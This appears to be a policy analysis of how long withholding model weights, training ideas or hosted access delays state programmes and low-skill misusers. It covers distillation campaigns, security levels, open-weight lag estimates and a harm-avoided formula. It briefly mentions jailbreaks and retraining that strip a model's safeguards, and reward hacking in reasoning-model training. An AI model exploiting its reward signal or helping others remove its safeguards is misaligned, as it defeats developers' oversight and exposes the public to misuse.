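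None of this measures how much of the Chinese companies' progress came from distillation, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out, but the published numbers allow a rough check. R1's 800,000 worked examples averaged about 5,400 tokens, or 4.3 billion in total. The agencies say billions of tokens were extracted, which is enough for a set of that size. V3's main training run, however, used 14.8 trillion tokens. Even if each of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba had been as long as an average R1 example, they would have totaled only about 0.8 trillion.

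Distillation could therefore have replaced much of the later training, where a model learns to reason and use tools, but hardly any of the main run. A company still had to build a competent base model with its own processors and staff. Anthropic accepts part of this when it argues that extraction on this scale needs advanced chips. It attributes a "significant part" of the recent gains to distillation, which fits the arithmetic better than the agencies' word "core". However, a few billion well-chosen tokens may matter far more than you would expect from their number. For R1, the rise in R1-Zero's score and the later replications are good evidence that the reasoning method works without anyone else's answers.

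A company also has to repeat distillation for every new model, which is presumably why MiniMax moved so fast. A company that depends on distillation stays behind the one it copies and does not learn how to train the next model, although it gains practice and a stronger model to work with.

If a developer sells hosted access, withholding the weights and the method cannot stop a well-funded lab from copying the model's abilities. The developer can only make copying slower and more expensive. The 16 million exchanges averaged roughly 700 per account, which is unremarkable for one customer, so the pattern appears only when many accounts are compared. Anthropic found that one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced the ones Anthropic banned. Martindale reports that developers may be able to stop direct attacks but have much more trouble with companies that buy other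 people's conversations with a model.

Weaker actors benefit when the distiller publishes its model's weights. Anthropic argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that publishing the weights would spread the abilities beyond any government's control. A low-skill misuser could then download a model close to the one the first developer had withheld.

### What it takes to keep an idea secret

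Ideas are harder to contain than weights, but some ideas are much harder to contain than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list six properties that affect how hard an idea is to protect and how attractive it is to steal.

Four factors affect how easily an idea can be protected: its size, the number of staff who need access to it, the medium that holds it (such as code, documents or people's memories) and its observability (how much an outsider can infer from the product). The other two affect its value. Transferability is how widely the idea applies to other models and tasks, and shelf life is how long it stays useful before someone else finds it or something better replaces it. The core of R1's method fits in a sentence, and customers could see that o1 reasoned at length, so an idea like that is about as hard to protect as any. A complicated system for running thousands of processors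 together is much easier to protect, because a spy would need tens of thousands of lines of code.

Valuable ideas can be small. Experts who advised RAND said that the mechanism at the centre of the transformer, one of the most important ideas in the field, was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They rated spying through people as the most serious threat, including staff who accidentally give things away at conferences. They also thought that even amateurs could obtain ideas through careless passwords, badly configured systems or talkative former employees.

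RAND's five security levels for ideas match the five levels of attacker it uses for weights, and each security level includes the weight protections of the same level.

| Level | Should stop most | What it adds to protect ideas | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Software that detects intrusions; private copies of AI models for internal tests | Hardly any |
| 2 | Individual professional hackers | Encrypted devices; sharing of sensitive work only within teams that need it; security training; exit procedures | Small |
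| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments with code names; no personal devices for research; monitoring for unusual staff behaviour | Noticeable |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; networks cut off from the internet; two people to open the most sensitive material | Severe |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states, perhaps | Hardened, isolated buildings; government-style vetting; nobody working in two top compartments | Changes how the organisation works |

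The upper levels are meant to keep any single employee, even one planted by a foreign government, from learning everything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the burden with an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, who prepares training data and wants to know how another team's training recipe responds to different data mixtures. At level 3, she receives a summary with the recipe removed, and the system logs the transfer. At level 4, two members of the other team have to approve it, and software marks her copy and tracks every document she bases on it. At level 5, she doesn't know who is on the other team. Administrators relay her request, a security officer reviews the answer, and two people carry it on a storage device to a handover point.

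Level 4 also intrudes on employees' private lives. The organisation screens them as they leave the building, reviews what they publish, restricts their foreign travel, requires them to report relationships and lets them work remotely only from approved places. It also bans AI programming assistants that run on anyone else's computers, which is a serious loss now that such assistants write so much of the code. Level 5 ends remote work on protected ideas and may require staff to live on site. The organisation may need a government's help to reach either level.

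The twenty experts behind these levels agreed on levels 1 and 2. Those from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the money, while those from intelligence work mostly thought them essential against states. People on both sides accepted that the strictest measures are costly and necessary against such attackers, but disagreed about whether the protection justifies the cost. Most of the panel were security specialists and only one was listed as an AI research expert, so the group was better placed to judge how spies work than how much the rules would slow research.

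The top security levels are harder to justify for ideas that soon become public. The buildings and vetting that level 5 requires can take years to arrange, and an idea like o1's may be public within months. A developer can't build such a facility to protect one discovery. To justify one, it would have to expect a steady supply of secrets worth stealing and believe that a leading state would make getting them a top priority.

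### Whether the months gained are worth the cost

The best argument for keeping ideas secret is that they add up quickly. From 2012 to 2023, progress in methods halved computing needs about every eight months. At that rate, a rival whose methods are two years behind needs about eight times as much computing to match the leader. Stealing all of the leader's ideas would help it as much as having eight times as many processors. For a country that cannot buy enough advanced chips, that might be worth more than any set of weights, and it would make export controls on chips much less effective. Anthropic makes a similar argument about distillation. A government that wants to keep a rival state behind would be inconsistent if it controlled chips but did not protect methods.

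By the same arithmetic, a short lead matters much less. A rival four months behind needs only about 1.4 times as much computing, which a well-funded lab can often buy. The calculation assumes smooth progress, and a single idea can matter far more than the average, as it did for reasoning models, though that idea stayed secret for only four months.

Known cases probably make secrets look shorter-lived than they are, because outsiders can see when a rival rediscovers an idea but can't count the ideas that remain secret. The passages that Anthropic had METR remove from its assessment suggest that the company thinks it still has ideas that rivals lack. So four months is good evidence about ideas that customers can see in a product, but poor evidence about a hidden trick that makes training cheaper.

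The best argument against secrecy is that it most hinders people nobody meant to stop. OpenAI's silence about o1 did not prevent a Chinese company from matching the model in about four months, but it kept independent researchers from examining how such models are made. Tunstall told Scientific American that it becomes very hard to judge whether developers' systems are dangerous unless they share much of the process. Willison objected as a customer, because he could no longer see how the model had arrived at an answer he was paying for. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages, but kept its own ability to monitor it for signs of manipulation.

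Keeping methods secret also does little to stop the misusers developers usually describe, such as fraudsters and amateur bomb-makers, because they need a finished model. R1's developers admit that jailbreaks can draw dangerous content out of it, that its better reasoning makes dangerous plans more workable, and that users can retrain away its protections. Only the last risk depends on DeepSeek having released the weights. The other two would exist on a hosted service too. If a developer published the same method but kept the weights, the main beneficiaries would be other laboratories and small teams working on open-weight models. Whether that is acceptable depends on how good those models already are.

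Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which ideas developers should share, and suggest that the answer may change as new abilities appear. The case for secrecy is strongest when the feared actor is a state with the means to use the idea, the idea cannot be detected in the product, and the developer has a long lead and a plan for using that lead. The case is weak for an idea that customers can see working, even an important one.

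Some disclosures help safety researchers without giving away much of the recipe. OpenAI reported o1's results on safety tests and mentioned that it had seen reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. The R1 paper gave more detail, warning that the problem gets worse when rewards come from another model instead of fixed rules, because the model in training can learn to exploit the other model's mistakes. For tasks without a reliable check, DeepSeek used examples labelled by people and kept the reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

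## Estimating how long a barrier lasts

Withholding a layer keeps an actor out until it gets that layer, or something equally good, by another route. Five routes cover most cases. Someone else may release an equivalent, or the actor may discover the idea independently, rebuild the work from a published description, steal the layer, or copy the model's abilities through distillation. To estimate how long the barrier lasts, the developer takes one actor at a time, puts a time on every route that actor could use, and picks the shortest:

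delay = the smallest, over the actor's open routes, of (time to get the layer or a substitute + time to make it usable)

The second term is small for stolen weights and large for a stolen idea.

### A state programme and a low-skill misuser

A hypothetical developer sells hosted access to a new model but withholds its weights, code and method. It wants to know how long a low-skill misuser and a state programme with a strong laboratory will each wait for a comparable model under their own control. The figures below are invented. They are in months and include the time to make the result usable.

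| Route | State programme | Low-skill misuser |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else releases a comparable open-weight model | 7 | 7 |
| Theft of the weights | 4 | Closed |
| Distillation through hosted access | 5 | Closed |
| Reimplementation from what staff publish and say in public | 9 | Closed |
| Independent discovery, then training | 12 | Closed |
| **Delay** | **4** | **7** |

The misuser cannot steal, distil or train a model, and cannot yet rely on an AI agent to rebuild one, so they have to wait until one is available to download.

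If the developer improves its security until theft would take two years, the state's delay rises by only one month, because distillation is now its fastest route. If the developer also stops selling access, the delay rises to seven months, at which point the state can download the same file as the misuser. More secrecy would not delay either of them further. A developer should therefore work out an actor's second-fastest route before working to close the fastest.

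Using a single figure for each route makes the barrier look stronger than it is. Four months is a best guess for theft, and any route might succeed sooner than its estimate. Suppose that after three months the chance of success is 30% for theft, 25% for distillation, 10% for reimplementation, 10% for someone else's release and 5% for independent discovery. If the routes are independent, the chance that all five have failed is 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 40%. The state therefore has a 60% chance of having a substitute a month earlier than the table suggests, while the misuser's chance is 10%. The routes overlap somewhat, since a careless conference talk can help both a rival and a spy, so 60% is probably a little high.

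### Waiting for someone with more money

The misuser's seven months depend entirely on other people. Some company has to obtain an equivalent model by its own fastest route and then decide to give it away:

misuser's delay = publisher's delay + time before it publishes

The barrier against low-skill misusers lasts only until the first better-funded actor publishes, however well the original developer guards its own files. In the example, a rival lab might take five months to distil the model and another two to release the weights. Slowing that lab also delays the misusers, so withholding a training idea can hold them back even if they could never have used the idea themselves.

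How long outsiders wait for downloadable weights depends on the motives of the companies that can match a model. Outsiders waited 23 months for weights of GPT-3's class, though other companies had matched it long before, but only about four months for an equal to o1, because DeepSeek chose to publish. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the release of its weights for 27 July.

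A few companies currently make that choice for everyone. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts it about three months behind the closed frontier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. If the Chinese companies had kept their weights private, a misuser would have had to use a model about three months further behind the frontier.

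A misuser who wants to run the model at home may have to wait even longer, until a small enough model catches up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics processors match the frontier within a year. Someone who rents a server or uses a hosting company can avoid that extra wait.

### How far open-weight models trail

Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, because outsiders can see when a model is released but not how long a theft takes.

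Epoch AI's main estimates use its Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a version restricted to cybersecurity tests. Raschka uses another combined score, from the company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he counts back from the day its weights came out to the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high.

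Two government bodies run the tests themselves. One is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. CAISI puts results from different tests on one scale by jointly estimating each model's ability and each task's difficulty. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half the tasks of some difficulty (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points higher solves about 91% of them (odds of 10 to 1).

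The other is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 narrow hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks range from those a data analyst might manage to those that take an expert with ten years' experience. AISI also tests models on simulated company networks, where they have to plan and carry out a long attack without help. One network has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

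| Source | What was compared with closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average of leading open-weight models | 3 months, or 7 index points |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same, since January 2026 | 4 months, or 8 index points |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 6 months (level with GPT-5.2) |
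| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 | 4 months (level with Claude Opus 4.6) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months, against 6 to 10 for models from January to September 2025 |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by 3 December |

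Most of these figures fall between three and eight months, but they differ on whether the lag is shrinking. AISI saw it narrow for cyber ability, while Epoch AI saw it widen slightly for general ability. The lag for a single model can also vary considerably between tests. AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well on the narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On the 32-step network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when new. CAISI's eight-month figure covers a wider range of subjects.

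Estimates disagree partly because they measure the lag on different dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although the model had not changed. Mantell and Stewart's estimate of six to seven months also counts back from the date of measurement. GLM-5.3 came out in August and scored 160 on the cyber index, just below the 162 of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out in April. By Raschka's rule, the lag at release was therefore about four months. The lag at release is the right measure of a misuser's wait, because the wait ends when the weights are released.

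The scores are also less precise than they look in the tables. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, Kimi K2.6 scored about 152, with a confidence interval of 148 to 159. That interval includes the central scores of both GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released the same week as Kimi K2.6. The estimated lag of any single model could therefore easily be wrong by several months, though an average over many models is steadier.

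All of these studies measure only gaps that open-weight models have already closed, because nobody knows how long the remaining gaps will last. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. A developer that has just made such a jump can use the measured lags as a starting estimate, but should allow for a longer lag.

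### Reasons to distrust the lag

These comparisons cover only closed models that companies have released, and companies finish their models before releasing them. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October, and its own staff presumably had it for longer. A lag counted from the public release therefore understates how long misusers wait after a laboratory first has an ability. Adding the extra time to the barrier could overstate it, however, because a rival may be hiding an equivalent too. Two companies made the April jump in the same month, so either would have been wrong to assume it was alone.

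Benchmarks can make open-weight models look better than they are. Researchers who compared 17 benchmarks in 2026 measured how many months open-weight models took to match each score that a closed model had reached first. The lag was roughly four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on private tests. Developers may have trained on the public questions or tuned their models to do well on that kind of test. Other factors may explain some of the difference by making the private lag look too long. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes serve the models badly, and companies with closed models had partial access to some of the private tests.

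GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Z.ai placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in capability. On a public test of fixing software, CAISI measured 75% for GLM-5.2 and 87% for Opus 4.8. On a private CAISI test of translating programs into another programming language, the scores were 42% and 61%. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on another of its own software tests. For a misuser whose task is unlike public benchmarks, the longer lag on CAISI's own tests is probably the better guide.

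The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi put the lag at four months or more, with a median guess of six. That was fewer months than before, but thezvi added that "the months are denser now". A Lyptus Research study, covered in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, measured how long human experts would need for the hacking tasks that models can complete. It found that this time had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open-weight models trailed by about the same 5.7 months, so they could handle tasks about half as long. At the older rate, a doubling every 9.8 months, the same lag would have left them able to handle tasks two-thirds as long.

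### A matching score and the ability to do harm

Kimi K3 did well on general rankings. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web interfaces. It did much worse on the hacking tests that the two government bodies published a week after its launch. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The most capable models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. On AISI's 32-step network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models.

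Yet it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and the testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. The test network had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show that it would succeed against a well-run company.

There was a similar disagreement over how close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) said that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". Epoch AI's cyber index put GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers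 say*, 2026). That was the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, but still behind the leading models. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger of open ones, but its claim concerned one ability, building working exploits without human help, and GLM-5.3 clearly has that.

How long a barrier prevents a specific harm depends on when an open-weight model becomes good enough to cause it, which can be long before open-weight models catch up with the frontier. A fraudster who needs fluent text has had a good enough model for years and gains nothing from a better one, whereas an attacker facing a well-defended bank may fail even with an open-weight model whose score matches the frontier's. Price also matters. AISI estimated that a full-length run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19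 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus run, a criminal could make about 70 with DeepSeek's weaker model, and might need only one to succeed.

### What a delay is worth

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, during which defenders with the best closed models can act before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A company gains nothing from a developer withholding its model if the company's software still has the same flaws when an open-weight equivalent appears.

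The value of a delay therefore depends on how long the defence takes. Four months is plenty for a browser maker that ships updates every week, but a hospital with old equipment may need years. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in The Next Web, argues that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Defenders also need access to a model to use its new abilities to find their own weaknesses, which is why Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders. Those outside such a programme may depend on open-weight models, so a longer wait for open weights leaves them worse off. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach.

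Attackers can still exploit a repaired flaw until the repair reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could attack six successive releases of Firefox by studying fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, after more than $100,000 of preparation and experiments. A similar effort against Chrome failed. The Epoch AI researchers recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship them, and then ship them faster. Otherwise, defenders who use the delay to repair their software may also show attackers where the flaws are, when those attackers can download a model able to exploit them.

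## Weighing threats from different actors in one decision

A developer that has estimated how long a barrier lasts against each actor still has to make one decision that affects all of them. Withholding the weights might delay a fraudster by seven months and a foreign government by four, but it also keeps the model from a hospital that wanted to look for flaws in its own software. The developer has to weigh these effects against one another to judge whether withholding is worthwhile.

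### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

A result that helps some people cause harm can help other people prevent it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines what determines which effect is larger.

An attacker gains nothing from a paper if they would have made the discovery themselves or learned it from another attacker. They also gain nothing if they cannot understand the paper, or lack the money and equipment to act on it. The attackers who gain most can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it, and Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". The zone depends on what is released. An original idea is most useful to highly capable actors who had narrowly missed it, while code and weights help weaker ones more.

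Defenders, too, gain from knowledge only if they lack it and can use it. Their gain also depends on whether a good defence exists and how easily it spreads. Programmers can usually repair a software flaw within weeks and send the repair to users automatically, so publishing flaws tends to help defenders, provided the software's maker is told first. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building. Nuclear technology is an extreme case, since the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help people protect themselves from a nuclear explosion.

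Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively placed AI research closer to locks than to software, because many misuses of AI exploit ordinary human habits. Criminals had recently cloned a chief executive's voice to deceive a company by phone, and no software update stops people from trusting a familiar voice. Detectors offer only limited help. In tests of Grover, a fake-news model, articles that got past the detector were harder to detect afterwards unless the detector was retrained on many of them. The defenders best placed to respond are often large companies such as Facebook. Publication helps them little, because their own researchers would probably have made the discovery anyway.

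Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that publishing AI research would weaken security in a significant fraction of cases. They left out the scientific and economic benefits of publication and meant their answer as one input to a decision.

Their contrast between AI and software has weakened since 2020, because some of the AI abilities that now worry developers most involve exploiting software. A defender with the same model can find and repair the same flaws. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, doubts that this is enough. An attacker needs only one working flaw, while a defender has to guard against all of them, and AI tools are not yet reliable enough for defenders to trust them in the systems most likely to be attacked.

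### Risk beyond what actors can already do

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what actors could already do without it. In the US government's review of open weights, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

1. The risk is larger with the weights public than with the same kind of model closed.
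2. It is larger than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models.
3. It goes beyond the risk from weights that are already public.

Marginal risk changes as public models improve. In 2024 NTIA thought that, in the near term, open weights might help attackers most with phishing and similar deception. Another fluent open-weight model now adds little to phishing, though phishing still does a lot of damage.

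NTIA drew on 332 public comments and concluded that the evidence showed neither that the government should restrict open weights nor that it would never need to. It recommended monitoring, including measuring how far open models lag behind closed ones. But it acknowledged that researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model may appear only when it is too late to withhold it. Two years later, the size of the added risk was still unclear, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

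Judging each release by its marginal risk can also miss a steady rise in danger, because each release raises the baseline for the next. If ten successive releases each raised the yearly chance of some attack by 8%, each increase would look minor, but together they would more than double the chance. When OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues judged the marginal risk small in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They added that developers should also watch absolute risk, because a series of releases could make public models dangerous even if no single release added much risk.

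A developer that measures a model's risk against a fixed baseline cannot excuse the model by pointing out that one released last month poses similar risks. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that OpenAI's policy on biological weapons uses such a baseline, measuring a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore the arguments that another group will soon publish the same thing and that a paper adds little to existing literature. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is good advice for a leading company whose example others follow, but poor advice for a small laboratory deciding alone about something anyone can already download, because its restraint would achieve nothing. A developer can estimate how much harm it would prevent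 by withholding alone, and how much all comparable developers would prevent by withholding together. If only joint restraint would prevent much harm, the developer needs an agreement with the others more than it needs to keep its own work secret. NTIA adds that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to release another.

### A formula for the harm avoided

A developer has to define an actor's skills and resources before it can estimate the actor's chance of success, but many developers have been vague. Zhang compared the published safety policies of twelve developers. The coding company Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars of computing, but others wrote of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without explaining the terms, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no actor at all.

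With the actors named, the comparison takes one formula:

harm avoided = sum over actor classes of (number of actors × fall in yearly chance of success × harm per success × delay in years) − cost to defenders and researchers

The number of actors includes only those who would try to cause the harm. The fall in chance is an actor's yearly chance of success if the developer publishes the layer, minus the chance if it doesn't. The fall is usually smaller than the chance with publication, because most actors have some other tool. The loss to defenders is measured over the same period as the delay.

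Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of cyber attacks from similar parts and asked experts how AI would change each one. They distinguished three effects: each attack is more likely to succeed, attackers can launch more attacks, and attackers can reach richer, better-defended targets. In the formula here, the first two raise the yearly chance and the third raises the harm per success.

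All the numbers in the following example are fictitious. One unit of harm is the damage that one successful low-skill misuser does.

| Layer withheld | Actors | Yearly chance if published | Yearly chance if withheld | Harm per success | Delay | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 10,000 low-skill misusers | 0.2% | 0.05% | 1 | 6 months | 7.5 |
| Weights | 5 state programmes | 40% | 38% | 100 | 3 months | 2.5 |
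| Idea | 10,000 low-skill misusers | No change | No change | 1 | None | 0 |
| Idea | 5 state programmes | 40% | 30% | 100 | 6 months | 25 |

For the misusers, the harm avoided is 10,000 × (0.002 − 0.0005) × 1 × 0.5 = 7.5. Withholding the weights avoids 10 units of harm in total and withholding the idea avoids 25, before subtracting any loss to defenders. A company that sells hosted access normally withholds both, so the result is mainly useful for deciding which one should get more of its security budget.

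The ranking depends heavily on how long the idea stays secret. If the states find it in one month, withholding it avoids about 4 units instead of 25, and withholding the weights becomes more valuable. The two are equally valuable if the idea stays secret for about two and a half months. At four months, roughly how long the method behind OpenAI's o1 stayed secret, withholding the idea avoids about 17 units.

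The example leaves out capable groups. Suppose there are 50 of them, withholding the weights cuts each group's yearly chance of success from 6% to 4% for six months, and each success causes 10 units of harm. Including them adds 5 units to the case for withholding the weights. Well-funded labs aren't in the table because they aren't trying to cause the harm, but they can change how long other actors are delayed. If withholding the idea also delays a company that will publish its weights by three months, low-skill misusers wait three months longer and the total for withholding the idea rises by 3.75. The zero in the misusers' row is right only if no such company exists.

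An average also treats many small harms as equivalent to one large harm with the same total. In the example, publishing the weights lets misusers succeed about 20 times a year instead of five, whereas harm from states comes in a few large events. Someone who would accept many frauds to prevent one disaster should count large harms more heavily. California's AI safety law, SB 53, in effect does this by focusing on risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Thousands of small frauds never reach that threshold.

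### Many weak actors, rival states or openness

People who accept the formula can still disagree about a release because they put different numbers into it. Those who would put weak actors first can point out that there are vastly more of them and that withholding a finished model works on them. Anterola and colleagues give the most detailed estimate for this view. They divided cyber attackers into five tiers, started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and calculated the extra harm from offering the public hosted access to a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The total was $67.9 billion a year. The two lowest tiers, which include phishing, common malware and ransomware against small companies, accounted for $49.65 billion of it, and the two highest for about $0.25 billion. They assumed that publishing the weights would double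 these extra harms.

This result follows from the assumptions, so it does not show that weak actors matter most. Anterola and colleagues chose their figures for each tier so that the total matched the $500 billion, and they say that the dominance of the low tiers is a modelling choice. They also assumed that a model of this kind would hardly help elite state hackers, and that defenders would gain nothing from AI. If AI defences stopped three-quarters of the added harm from the two lowest tiers, the total would fall to about $30.7 billion. They gave no figure for biological weapons because they thought the evidence was too thin. The estimate is still a useful reminder that ordinary crime does a great deal of harm, and that a developer worried only about spectacular attacks might overlook most of the damage.

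A government is more likely to worry about rival states. There are few of them, but each can do damage that no criminal gang can, and no police force can arrest a foreign intelligence service. A state can also use what it learns in weapons and spying for years, and it can get published weights as soon as they are released. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it. Keeping methods secret can also help preserve a national lead when the lead is long.

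Withholding does little to stop the strongest states, which weakens the case for putting states first. A strong programme can train its own model if it lacks the weights, and it may discover a withheld idea within months. The estimates for states are also the least certain. The example assumes that a state's success does 100 times as much harm as a misuser's, but nobody could defend that figure closely. At 33 times, withholding the weights and withholding the idea would avoid the same amount of harm. A developer that concentrates on states should therefore be able to say which programme it would slow, by how long, and what its own government or customers would do with the time. Otherwise, it may be imposing secrecy on its own researchers for little benefit.

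The case for openness starts with the burden that withholding places on defenders. Criminals use stolen accounts and states have their own laboratories, while honest people face refusals and waiting lists. More than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta, signed an open letter in 2026 supporting open weights. Astral Codex Ten summarises their side's argument as a version of the slogan about guns, that if governments outlaw AI then only outlaws will have it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that defenders can run an open-weight model on their own machines during an attack and adapt it to their own systems. Some research on how models work internally is also impossible without the weights.

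In the example, suppose that 2,000 organisations would each have used the published weights to prevent 0.02 units of harm a year. Over six months, withholding the weights avoids 10 units of harm but allows 20 units that these organisations would have prevented, a net increase of 10 units.

The weak point is the assumption that all 2,000 could have used the weights. Solaiman and colleagues observe in *Beyond Release* that the price of computing excludes many legitimate users from large open-weight models. A small hospital won't rent sixteen processors and hire someone to search its software for flaws, but it may buy protection from a security company, and a developer can check security companies before giving them access. If access for checked users restored three-quarters of the lost protection, defenders would lose 5 units instead of 20, and withholding would be better by 5 units. This wouldn't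 help defenders whom nobody thinks to check, such as a volunteer who maintains widely used free software in a country where the developer does no business. It also wouldn't help researchers who need to study the weights themselves.

The right priority depends on the release. For a model well behind the best public ones, withholding prevents almost no harm, so openness should take priority. Tse and colleagues likewise ask for only light checks on such models. The number of weak actors matters most when a finished tool is enough to cause the harm, as with deepfakes. Rival states should come first when the secret is a training method that customers can't see in the product.

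### "A state will get it anyway"

Withholding weights usually won't prevent a state with a strong laboratory from getting the same result, but it may still stop other actors. People often argue that withholding is pointless because a determined government will succeed anyway, but that alone doesn't justify publishing. In the example, leaving out the states altogether reduces the benefit of withholding the weights from 10 units to 7.5. Shevlane and Dafoe make the same point about GPT-2, warning researchers against judging a publication only by its effect on the most capable actors.

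The argument is weaker for states without a strong laboratory, and its strength also depends on which layer is withheld. A government may have engineers who could rebuild a model from a paper but nobody who would have thought of the paper's idea.

A researcher who publishes a training method because "an amateur couldn't do anything with it" makes the opposite mistake. Either claim might be a good reason to leave one type of actor out of the calculation.

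If every actor who would misuse a result can already get it, or something as good, withholding it doesn't make misuse by any of them less likely and only hinders defenders. The developer should then publish, or at least stop claiming that secrecy protects anyone.

### Matching the restraint to the actor

A developer has more choices than publishing everything or nothing. The restraints below differ mainly in whom they let through.

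| Restraint | Whom it holds back best | Who gets past it | What honest users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay until a defence is ready | Anyone who would not have made the discovery, if the defence works | Actors who make the discovery themselves | Time |
| Staged release | Low-skill misusers and capable groups, until the last stage | Everyone, once the last stage is public | Time, and the best version for a while |
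| Hosted access | Low-skill misusers who want a private copy without safeguards | Users with stolen accounts; labs that distil the model | Privacy, and the ability to study or change the model |
| Vetted access | Low-skill misusers and many criminals | States using front companies; insiders | Access, if they have no recognised employer or credentials |
| Tiered openness | Depends on the tier | Anyone who finds a danger that the tests missed | Access to the riskiest models |

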